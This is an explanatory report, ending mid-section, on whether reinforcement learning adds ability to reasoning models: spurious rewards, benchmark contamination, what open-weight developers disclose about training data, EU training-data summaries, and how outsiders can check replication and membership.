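| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of 64 earlier answers | 27.1 |
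| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing: a coin toss decided | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse under the meaningless rewards. Correct rewards worked clearly better on AIME 2025, whose questions were newer than any of the models. The other rewards changed Qwen's score on that test by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

Part of the explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math learned in pretraining to reason by often writing Python code, although it can't run the code. Its answers were correct 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Random rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%. If the two accuracies stayed fixed, a rise to 90% would add only about 8 points, so something else must have contributed to the 21.4-point gain.

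Rewards assigned by coin toss should raise each token's probability as often as they lower it. In their February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to GRPO's clipping, which makes these updates uneven. Once a token's probability moves past either clip limit, only updates that move it back toward its earlier value still count. A very likely token can never reach the upper limit, so clipping can only correct it upward, which strengthens behaviors that were already likely.

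### Benchmarks the model had already seen

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed the simpler explanation that Qwen2.5's training data included the test problems. They gave models the first 60% of each problem's text and counted how often the models reproduced the rest word for word.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
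| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, many of which can't be solved from the text provided. It correctly answered 2.0% of the truncated LiveMathBench problems.

Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps so that models could not rely on memory. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and its average reward rose above the best of 16 attempts by the model before reinforcement learning. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance. The results are evidence of contamination, and also of new ability, since the model apparently learned to chain single steps it could already do.

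They also found that the chat template lowered the base model's starting score. Much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 only brought the model back to the score it got without the template before reinforcement learning. A team that measures its baseline in an unfamiliar format can therefore mistake adjustment to the format for better reasoning.

Memorized test questions don't explain every case in which meaningless rewards help. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that such rewards helped Llama on two kinds of logic puzzle. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested random rewards on newly generated word problems, using checkpoints of OLMo-2, whose training data is public. The rewards did little for checkpoints from the main part of pretraining, but produced large gains in some runs that started from a later stage with more task-focused data. In one set of 16 runs,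 the best run's score rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, while the average gain was 4.5 points, so a team that reported only its best run could credit a new method with a gain that came from luck.

The meaning of a reinforcement learning result can therefore depend on the model's pretraining data. Suppose a developer reports that a new reward raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 25 points. Assigning rewards at random raises it by 21.4 points. The same 25-point gain would be much stronger evidence of added ability in a model that hadn't seen the problems or picked up the code-writing habit in pretraining, but an outsider who doesn't know the pretraining data can't tell which case applies.

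Contamination also distorts pass@k, usually in the base model's favor. A base model that has memorized an answer is likely to produce it at least once in 256 attempts, so reinforcement learning seems to add nothing. This weakens the comparisons on MATH-500 and AIME 2024, but it doesn't explain the base model's lead on Minerva, where Wu and colleagues found almost no word-for-word recall.

### Where the question stands in late 2026

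The claim that reinforcement learning never takes a model beyond what its base model can do dates from 2025. It was based on short training runs on models with at most 32 billion parameters, many of them from the Qwen family, and it relied on averages that can hide gains. In later experiments, small models learned to solve problems they could not solve before training, especially when the training concentrated on hard problems.

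Sharpening is still the larger effect in most of these tests. Another paper from November 2026, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, concludes that training changes which answers a model gives but leaves its internal representations of arithmetic errors largely unchanged. The gains in coverage have been small, often a point or two, and none of these studies tested a model on the scale of Kimi K3 or DeepSeek-V4. Reflection used more GPU time for Beam's reinforcement learning than for its pretraining, so the 2025 results are weak evidence of what a run like that can teach a model.

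A developer can test whether reinforcement learning added ability to its own model by keeping the checkpoint from just before that training. It can then sample both models at least 256 times per problem, using problems written after the pretraining data was collected and the prompt format that works best for each model. It can then count the problems that only the later model solved and those that only the earlier one solved. Sampling the earlier model a second time shows how many apparent gains would have turned up by chance.

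## What public documents state and omit when data is withheld

Most developers of open-weight models keep their training data private, so outsiders have to judge the training from the documents that come with the weights. These documents differ a lot in purpose and detail.

### The documents in a release

A launch post mostly covers benchmark scores, prices and examples of use. A technical report describes how the developer built and trained the model, usually with experiments. A model card is a shorter reference document on what the model is for, how to run it and how the developer tested it. The license states what users may do with the weights. The weights also come with configuration files and a chat template, which describe the finished model more reliably than the written documents do because the software has to use them.

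A model's public documents can appear at different times. The July 16, 2026 launch post for *Kimi K3* left the details of training and evaluation to a later technical report. Before that report, *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* listed the training data, training methods, license and number of active parameters as undisclosed, and estimated 50 billion active parameters per token. Moonshot published the weights, the license and a 47-page report on July 27. The actual number of active parameters was 104.2 billion, more than twice the estimate.

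Some open-weight models use standard licenses, and others have licenses written for them. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a common permissive license. Moonshot wrote its own license for K3, and 许 (2026) describes its two commercial conditions in *一百万Token之外，Kimi K3开始学习“暂停”*. A company that sells access to the model as a service needs a separate agreement if it and its affiliates earn more than $20 million over 12 consecutive months. A commercial product built on K3 must display the model's name prominently if it has more than 100 million monthly users or earns more than $20 million a month. A company that hosts K3 and has $30 million in annual revenue would need Moonshot's agreement. An accounting app built on K3 with the same revenue averages $2.5 million a month, so neither condition would apply unless it had more than 100 million monthly users.

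One release can also include several licenses. According to outside study notes on *Kimi K3*, six engineering repositories are under the permissive MIT or Apache 2.0 licenses, while the weights have stricter terms. Amazon wrote its own license for Ergo, so even a company that knows the standard licenses has to read the terms.

### What the releases disclose

The table rates how fully public documents describe three models. "Partly" means the developer describes an item, but without enough detail for another team to repeat it. A cell without a rating gives the nearest related information.

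| Item | gpt-oss (2025) | DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | Kimi K3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source and number of instruction examples | Not stated | Partly: grouped by domain | Data kept private |
| Reinforcement learning prompts | Partly: coding, math, science and more | Partly: domains named | Partly: synthetic tasks in three domains |
| Rewards | Partly: no direct pressure on the chain of thought | Partly: types described, penalty sizes missing | Partly: reward models kept private |
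| Algorithm | Partly: "similar" to that of o3 | Stated: GRPO, then on-policy distillation | Stated: specialists, then on-policy distillation |
| Hyperparameters | Not stated | Partly: close to earlier work | Full training pipeline kept private |
| Teacher models | Not stated | Partly: more than ten of its own specialists | Stated: nine of its own specialists |
| Environments | Partly: types of tool | Partly: the sandbox platform | Partly: numbers of sandboxes and images |
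| Compute | Partly: total GPU-hours | Partly: number of pretraining tokens | Not stated for pretraining |
| Safety training | Partly: methods named | No section devoted to it | A test of hacking ability |
| Evaluation settings | Partly: effort levels, but not the coding tools | Stated: effort modes and token limits | Stated: effort, sampling and agent program |

Developers disclose more about algorithms than about data. Another team could use the published formula to implement DeepSeek-V4's distillation, but it would have to choose its own prompts, examples and penalties.

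The documents also differ in which compute figures they disclose. OpenAI gives 2.1 million GPU-hours for gpt-oss-120b but does not divide them between pretraining and reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-V4* gives 33 trillion pretraining tokens for the Pro model and 32 trillion for Flash. *Kimi K3* does not give the number or type of chips, the GPU-hours or the total tokens for its main pretraining run. Moonshot does say that K3 gets about 2.5 times as much capability from each unit of compute as Kimi K2, but without a compute figure for either model, readers can't use that ratio to work out how much compute K3 used.

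Thinking Machines Lab says that it pretrained Inkling on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. It also trained the model in several agent programs and randomized the tools and their input formats so that it would not depend on any one set. Another team could try this method, but to estimate the effort, it would also need to know the number of programs and tools.

Reflection gives unusually clear compute figures for Beam, which work out to about 4.1 million GPU-hours for pretraining and 7.1 million for reinforcement learning. Deutscher (2026), in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*, describes the "post-training recipes" as code templates that users can fine-tune the model with. They come with tools for measuring how a change affects the model's abilities and safety guardrails. Despite their name, the recipes do not document how Reflection trained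 Beam.

Amazon's launch post for Ergo is most informative about evaluation. It marks which scores come from Amazon's own runs and which come from independent leaderboards. On FrontierSWE v2, a coding benchmark, Amazon ranks Ergo first among open-weight models with 31.5, ahead of Z.ai's GLM 5.3 with 30.2. Ergo's score is from Amazon's own run and GLM's is from a public leaderboard, so differences in setup could account for the 1.3-point gap.

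The model card for *Kimi K3* compares scores on the coding benchmark DeepSWE that come from different sources. Moonshot ran K3 in its own agent program, Kimi Code, but took GLM-5.2's score from that model's launch post and the remaining scores from the official leaderboard. The card also gives K3's leaderboard score of 67.3, which came from a different agent program and helps readers separate the model's skill from the effect of the program around it.

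Missing settings can matter a great deal. OpenAI did not publish the tools or agent program behind gpt-oss's coding scores, so Mavrin had to reconstruct them.

### How to read stock phrases

The introduction to *DeepSeek-V4* describes the instruction data as "high-quality, domain-specific data". Readers can tell from this that DeepSeek sorted the examples by subject and filtered or selected them, but the phrase could describe 20,000 solutions written by mathematicians or two million generated by another model. A useful description says where the prompts came from, who or what wrote the answers, how the examples were filtered and how many remained. DeepSeek published most of these details for R1.

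A phrase such as "hyper-parameters closely aligned with prior research" is only as informative as the research it refers to, and DeepSeek's own earlier models differ in settings such as the weight of the KL penalty. A team trying to repeat V4's training can start its tests from the earlier values, but it can't assume that V4 used any of them.

A document can also refer to a method that isn't fully public. OpenAI says it trained gpt-oss with methods similar to those it used for o3, but it has never published o3's full method.

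Lists of possible data sources are often the least informative statements. In its *Generative AI Development Disclosure*, Amazon says it "may" train on licensed, proprietary, synthetic and open-source datasets and on public content, including web pages. Almost any dataset fits one of those categories, and "may" leaves open whether Amazon used any particular one. The disclosure covers Amazon's AI services in general, so it is not evidence about Ergo.

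"Publicly available" means that the developer could obtain the text, not that the owner agreed to its use. "Held-out" means only that the test data was kept out of training. Amazon tested Ergo on held-out tasks from its own businesses. On the software engineering tasks in this set, Ergo scored 65.4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 58.6, although Kimi led on the public DeepSWE benchmark by 77.9 to 74.2. Ergo couldn't have memorized the answers to the held-out tasks, but it may still have had an advantage from training on similar work. Outsiders can't check this because they can't run the private test.

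### Why developers withhold data

In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI left out the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing "the competitive landscape" and safety. Competition is the simplest explanation for keeping post-training data secret. A rival can copy a published algorithm in days, but building good tasks and reliable graders takes months. Raoof and colleagues needed more than 100 experiments to choose the data for one small agent.

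Copyright gives developers a legal reason not to disclose their training data. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated copies of roughly 500,000 books, or about $3,000 per book. Authors can sue more easily when they know that a developer has copied their work, so a detailed list of sources would help them identify possible claims. Few developers would give this as their reason, so it is hard to tell how much it matters compared with competition.

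Privacy is a strong reason to withhold some data, such as medical records or users' conversations, because removing names doesn't always prevent someone from identifying the people involved. Safety is also a reason to withhold dangerous material. OpenAI filtered text on biological and chemical weapons out of gpt-oss's pretraining data, and publishing the removed text would spread the information the filter was meant to restrict.

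One reason to disclose training data is that outsiders need it as evidence when they evaluate a model's results, as the dispute over Qwen2.5's benchmark gains showed. Copyright owners also need to know that their work was used before they can object or ask for payment. Companies that build on a model inherit any legal or quality problems in its data.

None of the reasons for withholding training data justifies withholding every fact about it. DeepSeek published a table of R1's training examples, with counts and average lengths by subject, without identifying any patient or revealing copyrighted text. It included those details when the paper appeared in *Nature*, after reviewers had asked for more information about the data. Competition is the only one of these reasons that also explains keeping such counts private. It's a legitimate commercial reason, but readers should then give less weight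 to claims that depend on the missing details.

### Allegations of copying rival models

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Training on a stronger model's answers is a standard technique, but Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude to build competing models. That same month, OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US House committee.

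| Developer | Exchanges alleged by Anthropic | What they were allegedly for |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Written reasoning and grading against rubrics |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding and computer use |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents and tool use |

Anthropic said it traced the accounts through network addresses, request data and other technical signs. It did not publish the exchanges, so outsiders can't check the attribution or see what the developers did with the text.

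The numbers alone don't show how much the models gained. R1's second round of tuning used more than five times as many examples as the exchanges Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek. Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges could cover far fewer tasks, because an agent sends a new request after every tool call. At 50 calls per task, they would amount to about 68,000 complete tasks, fewer than the 100,000 traces in Raoof and colleagues' small project. A modest amount of text can still matter if, for example, a developer uses grades from Claude to train a reward model, which would then influence millions of rollouts.

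DeepSeek had responded to an earlier version of the accusation in 2025, when it told *Nature*'s reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though R1's base model had been trained on web pages that contained AI-generated text. This reply was about R1, so it doesn't address what Anthropic alleged a year later. Other critics pointed to the lawsuits over Anthropic's own training data. Anthropic may be inconsistent, but that doesn't affect whether the three companies broke its terms.

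*Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* notes that Moonshot used its own models as K3's teachers, but this doesn't establish where the teachers' training data came from. A developer's own specialist model could still have been trained first on examples generated by a rival's model.

Microsoft AI makes a much broader statement about MAI-Thinking-1, saying it trained the model "without distillation from third-party models". It also gives a technical reason, arguing that abilities learned by imitation are harder to steer and less robust over a long reinforcement learning run. The model had not been trained on reasoning traces before reinforcement learning began.

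The term "third-party" does not rule out training on Microsoft's own models' outputs, which Microsoft did when it tuned new copies on rollouts from failed runs. Microsoft used no synthetic text from language models in pretraining, but says only that it tried to remove AI-generated text from the material it collected. Some probably remained, since no filter catches all of it. Microsoft's claim is still specific enough that finding a dataset of another company's model outputs in the training mix would disprove it, whereas no discovery could contradict the phrase "high-quality data".

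### The EU's training-data summaries

Since August 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they used for training. For models already on the market by that date, such as DeepSeek-R1, companies have until August 2027. OpenAI released gpt-oss three days too late for that extension to apply to the model.

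The European Commission's official template has three parts. The first identifies the company and the model, and gives the type and rough amount of data. For text, the company chooses from three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. The second covers sources: public datasets, licensed and other private data, web pages, user data and synthetic data. A large company must list the top 10% of the web domains it collected from, measured by amount of content. The third explains how the company respected copyright owners' opt-outs and removed illegal content.

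The template covers post-training as well as pretraining. A company that trained on synthetic data must name the general-purpose models that generated it, if they are on the market, so an honest summary should reveal any such rival model used as a teacher. The summary won't include the rewards, the algorithm or the number of reinforcement learning prompts, because the template is mainly meant to help copyright owners and others enforce their rights.

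The Act exempts developers of open models from preparing technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary. The exemption applies only to models with a free and open license. The Commission's guidelines exclude licenses that set limits based on the number of users or require separate commercial terms for certain uses. Kimi K3's license would probably be excluded.

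The exemption disappears for models with "systemic risk", a category that the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A standard estimate of training compute is six operations per active parameter per token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion pretraining tokens, which gives

6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) = 9.7 × 10²⁴

This is just under the limit, and using another 4% of that compute for post-training would push the model over it. The same estimate for Inkling is 1.1 × 10²⁵, just above the limit. K3 would reach the limit after about 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot has not published K3's token count, but DeepSeek and Thinking Machines used at least twice that many.

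A team that fine-tunes someone else's open model usually doesn't take on these duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, it becomes the provider of a new model only if its training uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original, and then it has to document only what it changed.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

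Some companies published their summaries late. *Nova 2 Lite* (2026), by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, evaluates the summary for a closed model that Amazon released in December 2025. AIAL found that Amazon had last updated the summary on July 27, 2026, six days before enforcement began. It rated the document as a whole at 100 for completeness but 60 for correctness. AIAL could not find a summary for another entry, *Amazon Nova 2*. Regulators can ask for the records underlying a summary, but readers cannot.

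### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index compares what developers disclose. Researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) and other universities published its third edition in December 2025. They scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. The indicators cover how each company builds its main model, what the model can do and how people use it. Some companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers gathered public information about the others.

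Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report* shows how strict the scoring is. One indicator is whether a company discloses its five largest sources of licensed data. Amazon named a licensing agreement with *The New York Times* but got no point, because it did not make clear whether that was its only source. Scoring a partial answer the same as no answer keeps companies from earning points with vague statements, but it also means that two companies with the same score may have disclosed different amounts.

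The average score was 41. These are the scores of companies that publish the weights of some or all of their models:

| Company | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM | 95 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 |
| Amazon | 39 |
| OpenAI | 35 |
| DeepSeek | 32 |
| Meta | 31 |
| Alibaba | 26 |
| Mistral | 18 |

Anthropic, which keeps its weights private, scored 46, higher than six of the companies in the table. Publishing weights and explaining how they were made are separate decisions, and IBM's score shows that a commercial developer can do both. In 2024, Meta scored 60 and Mistral scored 55. Their scores fell partly because the indicators are new and harder, so the two editions don't measure exactly the same thing.

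The scores apply to each company's main model at the time, and the main models of OpenAI and Amazon were closed. The scores are therefore weak evidence about gpt-oss and no evidence about Ergo, which Amazon released a year later. The 13 companies did not include Moonshot, Reflection or Thinking Machines.

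## Checking a described recipe from outside

An outsider can test a developer's account of how it trained a model by repeating the recipe or examining the released files. Repeating the recipe gives stronger evidence, but it is expensive and depends on details that most developers withhold.

### Open-R1 and the missing parts of R1

DeepSeek released R1's weights in January 2025 but did not release the training data or code. The same month, Hugging Face's *Open-R1* announced a project to rebuild both. Slides from the Swiss open source association CH Open (2025) list what the R1 paper left out: the training code, the verifiers, the data and how the method scaled.

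Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, planned to train small models on R1's answers, as DeepSeek had, then repeat R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, and finally take a base model through every stage. For the first step, it needed a substitute for DeepSeek's roughly 800,000 examples, so it had R1 generate new solutions to problems. Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025), a February update, describes 220,000 math solutions made this way. By May the project had 350,000 checked examples in math, code and science. The table, from the project's code page (Hugging Face's *Open R1*), compares the model trained on these examples with the one DeepSeek had trained from the same base model.

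| Model with 7 billion parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's | 52.7 | 89.0 | 52.8 | 39.4 |
| DeepSeek's | 51.3 | 93.5 | 52.4 | 37.4 |

Hugging Face came close to the original results with less than half as many training examples, except on MATH-500. But both models learned from R1's answers, so the match confirms that those answers are good training data without showing how R1 itself learned to reason. The project's code page marks only the first step as complete.

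Hugging Face also retested DeepSeek's six distilled models. Most scores were within 3 points of the published ones, but the 70-billion-parameter model scored 63.0 on AIME 2024, compared with the published 70.0. Hugging Face suspects the difference comes from the number of samples per problem. DeepSeek used between 4 and 64 and didn't say how many it used for each benchmark. If both had used 64, a 7-point gap would be over four times its standard error, so sampling noise is a good explanation only if DeepSeek used far fewer.

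Other missing details mattered a lot. Hugging Face's March update on coding, *Open R1* (2025), reports that each doubling of the learning rate added almost 10 points on LiveCodeBench. Packing several examples into one fixed-length block, a common way to save compute, left the model barely able to solve the problems.

The verifiers were harder to replace because public datasets lack the longer, harder test cases. The contest site Codeforces shows only those of up to about 500 characters. R1's solutions to seven problems passed every public test, but all seven failed the full tests when Hugging Face submitted them. A team that trained on the public tests would reward wrong programs, and nobody outside DeepSeek knows how good DeepSeek's own tests were.

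### Olmo 3: a score for every stage

With a fully open release, nobody has to guess at these details. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and link to the data, code, training logs and intermediate checkpoints. The reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, went through three stages of post-training:

- instruction tuning on about 2.25 million examples, with reasoning written mainly by Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1
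- DPO on 200,000 pairs, each with a better answer from Qwen3-32B and a worse one from the tiny Qwen3-0.6B
- reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts in math, coding, precise instructions and chat, with a version of GRPO that includes most of the changes from DAPO and Dr. GRPO

Ai2 later extended the last stage from 750 updates to 2,300, which took another 21 days on 224 GPUs, and called the result Olmo 3.1. The table gives scores for the 32-billion-parameter model.

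| Benchmark | Instruction tuning | DPO | Olmo 3 | Olmo 3.1 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 | 70.9 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 | 88.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 | 90.2 |
| IFEval | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 | 86.5 |
| IFBench | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 | 37.3 |
| GPQA | 55.7 | 57.6 | 58.1 | 56.7 | 67.3 |
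| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 | 75.6 |

DPO helped most with coding and chat. Reinforcement learning helped most with precise instructions, but the longer run erased the chat gain from DPO. In its announcement, *Olmo 3*, Ai2 also credits the longer run with stronger coding, but the three coding scores in the technical report changed by at most 0.3 points.

Ettinger and colleagues tested what each training stage adds to the 7-billion-parameter model. The average score was 70.1 after instruction tuning alone, 72.7 with DPO added, 71.9 with reinforcement learning added and 74.1 with both. These are single runs, so it is uncertain whether DPO or reinforcement learning adds more. In another test, instruction tuning on the better answers from the DPO pairs lowered the average from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. The description "trained on answers from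 Qwen3-32B", with no further detail, would fit both the instruction tuning and the DPO in that test.

Anyone can repeat Ai2's steps, but even this release can't be traced all the way back, because its examples came from QwQ-32B and R1, whose own training data is private.

### K2-Horizon: the same openness at a larger scale

*K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six fully open models released in November 2026. The largest has 375 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active for any token. The release includes 380 checkpoints and 21.6 terabytes of training data. For post-training, the team published the programs that generate the data but not the data itself. When those programs use a language model to write examples, a second run will produce different text, so another team can repeat the method but can't recreate the exact dataset.

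The large model's recipe puts reinforcement learning before fine-tuning, the reverse of the usual order. The team used reinforcement learning to train five specialist models, starting from the pretrained model, and merged their weights in a few minutes. It then fine-tuned the merged model on about 330 billion tokens, roughly 77 times as much text as in R1's second round of tuning.

*K2-Horizon* compares this model with four open-weight models from around the same time: GLM-5.2, MiniMax M3, Nemotron 3 Ultra and Inkling. The model came first or second on most agent and coding tests, despite being smaller than most of the others, but was weaker on expert-level science. The comparison leaves out Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model. Olmo 3.1 has similarly mixed results against Qwen3-32B, which is several months older. Olmo leads on competition math and following precise instructions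 but trails by about 11 points on GPQA and 7 on LiveCodeBench. Ettinger and colleagues note that Olmo was trained on about a sixth as many tokens as Qwen. Fully open models are no longer necessarily weak, though these two still lag in science.

### Experiments that need the whole release

Intermediate checkpoints let researchers find the stage at which a change happened. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) uses 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints to study when a model's answers become more alike. It also tests the reasoning checkpoints with an empty chain of thought, which separates the effect of writing out reasoning from the effect of the changed weights. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares base and post-trained versions of six models, but it follows the change stage by stage only for OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Apertus, because only their developers had released the intermediate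 checkpoints.

Open data allows cleaner tests of reinforcement learning. Ai2 filtered one set of training prompts to remove anything that overlapped with Olmo 3's pretraining data, so a gain on those prompts can't come from remembered answers. The same check would have settled much of the dispute over Qwen2.5's math scores. K2-Horizon's four middle-sized models trained on the same 22 trillion tokens, so researchers can study the effect of size separately from the effect of data.

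Most outsiders still cannot repeat the full training process. Ettinger and colleagues put the original 32-billion-parameter run at 56 days on 1,024 GPUs, or $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Post-training took about nine of those days, and a team that starts from a released checkpoint can repeat a single stage without rerunning the earlier ones.

### One algorithm name, many programs

If a developer says only that it used GRPO, someone who wants to repeat the run has to pick a framework, and each framework makes dozens of smaller choices. In *From RL Papers to Framework Code*, Pan (2026) traced the code of seven open-source reinforcement learning frameworks: verl, TRL, OpenRLHF, NeMo-RL, ROLL, slime and AReaL. The setting for DAPO's higher upper clip limit is called `clip_ratio_high` in verl, `epsilon_high` in TRL and `eps_clip_low_high` in OpenRLHF.

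Defaults differ too, and they change. Pan counted 426 times that a framework added an option, removed one or changed an option's default. TRL sets the KL penalty to zero unless the user changes it, and in August 2025 it began averaging the loss over all tokens by default. Two teams that ran "GRPO in TRL" with default settings, one in July and one in September, would have optimized different losses.

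How a library handles errors can also change the update. Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) found in *Rollout Cards* that when a reward program crashes, one library records a reward of 0, while TRL treats a missing reward as missing. Suppose that in a group of eight rollouts, two are scored correct and the reward program crashes on one other. If the library counts the crash as 0, the mean is 0.25 and the crashed rollout gets an advantage of −0.25 (without division by the standard deviation), even if its answer was right. If the library excludes it, the mean is 0.29 and the crashed rollout has no effect.

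Technical reports rarely answer such questions. Pan read 13 reports on open-weight models with at least 100 billion parameters. Only four named one of the seven frameworks, and only six mentioned using any of 13 widely available refinements. Pan studied which methods the frameworks contain but did not study how much the differences affect results.

Some findings do hold when the training software changes. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026) repeated a comparison of GRPO and on-policy distillation on two versions of verl and on a library from Thinking Machines Lab. GRPO produced more improvement from the same compute every time. An outsider can reasonably hope to confirm which of two methods is better, but shouldn't expect to match a score exactly.

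Scores also vary with the program used to compute them. Masters and colleagues cite a case in which the same weights scored 63.7 on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, with one program and 48.8 with another. They also examined 50 popular training and evaluation projects and found that none reported the number of failed runs next to the score.

### Templates and earlier checkpoints

The files that come with the weights are the easiest evidence to check. A chat template and its special tokens show which roles, tool calls and reasoning settings the software expects, but they are weak evidence of how a model was trained. Hugging Face warns that Qwen's base models, unlike most base models, come with a chat template, so a template does not prove that a model was instruction-tuned.

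Templates can also hint at how a model was trained. The template for DeepSeek's distilled models inserts the opening reasoning tag for the model. Hugging Face found that its own coding model reasoned at length about contest problems but answered "What is 1+1?" in its old style unless the software inserted the tag. Hugging Face suggests that DeepSeek had the same problem, but this is only a guess, because Hugging Face started from a model that already followed instructions, while DeepSeek started its 7-billion-parameter model from a base model.

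Comparing a base model with its final version shows how much post-training changed, but not which stage was responsible. On IFEval, Olmo 3 fell 3.3 points with DPO and then gained 8.4 with reinforcement learning. Someone with only the instruction-tuned and final models would see a single gain of 5.1. Ettinger and colleagues found that scores from repeated tests of the same model had a standard deviation of 0.9 points on IFEval and 1.5 on GPQA, so the gain from reinforcement learning on IFEval is clear, while the 0.5-point gain on GPQA could easily be noise. Nobody outside Alibaba can compare Qwen3-32B with its base model, because Alibaba has not released the base model.

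### Problems written after the release

A model can't have memorized a problem that didn't exist when its developer published the weights. DeepSeek released R1's 32-billion-parameter distilled model in January 2025, before that year's AIME. In Ettinger and colleagues' tests, the model scored 70.3 on AIME 2024 and 56.3 on AIME 2025.

The 14-point drop may be only weak evidence of memorization, because each exam has just 30 problems. If each exam's problems are a sample from a larger pool, the standard error of the difference could be as high as 12 points. Averaging many attempts at each problem doesn't remove this uncertainty, which comes from the choice of problems.

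The 2025 exam may also have been harder. After instruction tuning, Olmo 3 scored 7.3 points lower on it than on the earlier exam, although Ai2 had filtered the post-training data for matches with both. If difficulty caused that drop, it would explain about half of the R1 model's drop. The rest could come from memorization, similarity between old problems and the training data, or chance. A good score on new problems is evidence that a skill is real, but it doesn't show whether the model learned it from reinforcement learning or from a teacher model's answers.

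### Membership tests

A membership test checks whether a particular text was in the training data. Wu and colleagues used the simplest version, the text-completion test, to show that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorized many MATH-500 problems. The model completed none of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, which could not have been in its training data, so the test raised no false alarms on them. A test that wrongly flagged 10% of unseen problems would have only about a 4% chance of flagging none of 30, so its false-alarm rate is probably below 10%.

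The test misses any text that the model was trained on but can't reproduce. A more sensitive version compares the model's loss on a suspected text with its loss on similar text written after the training data was collected. An unusually low loss suggests that the model was trained on the text, but false alarms matter more when few of the candidates were in the training data. For example, if 1% of the tested documents were in the training data, a test that detects 60% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the others would be right about only about 11% of the documents it flags.

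Both versions are poorly suited to reinforcement learning prompts. The training program masks the prompt, so a model can train on a problem many times without learning to recite it.

When training data is public, researchers can search it for test problems instead of inferring whether they were included. Ai2 removed training examples that contained at least half of a test problem's eight-token sequences. This can miss reworded copies. A 27-token problem has 20 such sequences, and changing two well-spaced tokens changes 16 of them, leaving four when a match requires ten. Public data also lets researchers measure the error rate of a membership test, which predicts whether a model was trained on a given text, because they can check the predictions against the data.

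### Signs of a teacher model

A model that gives another model's name when asked who made it may have trained on that model's answers. This test can miss such training. Olmo 3 was trained on examples from QwQ-32B and R1, but Ai2 removed answers that mentioned other developers and added 290 prompts about Olmo's identity, so Olmo 3 is unlikely to name either model. The test can also give a false positive, since R1 could have learned OpenAI's name from the AI-written web pages in its base model's training data.

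Writing style and token probabilities are harder to clean up. An assessor can train a program to tell candidate teachers' texts apart and then apply it to the model in question. The assessor has to measure the program's error rate on students with documented teachers, such as Olmo 3, rather than on the teachers' own texts, because a student's style also reflects its base model and later training. If the program must choose from a list, it will pick one of the listed models even when the true teacher isn't among them.

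Even a correct match doesn't show how the developer got the text. Hugging Face has published 350,000 of R1's solutions, so a model can sound like R1 even if its developer never ran R1. The weights alone therefore can't settle claims like Anthropic's about fraudulent accounts.

### A procedure for the assessor

Suppose a developer says it "trained with reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks". An assessor could check the claim in this order:

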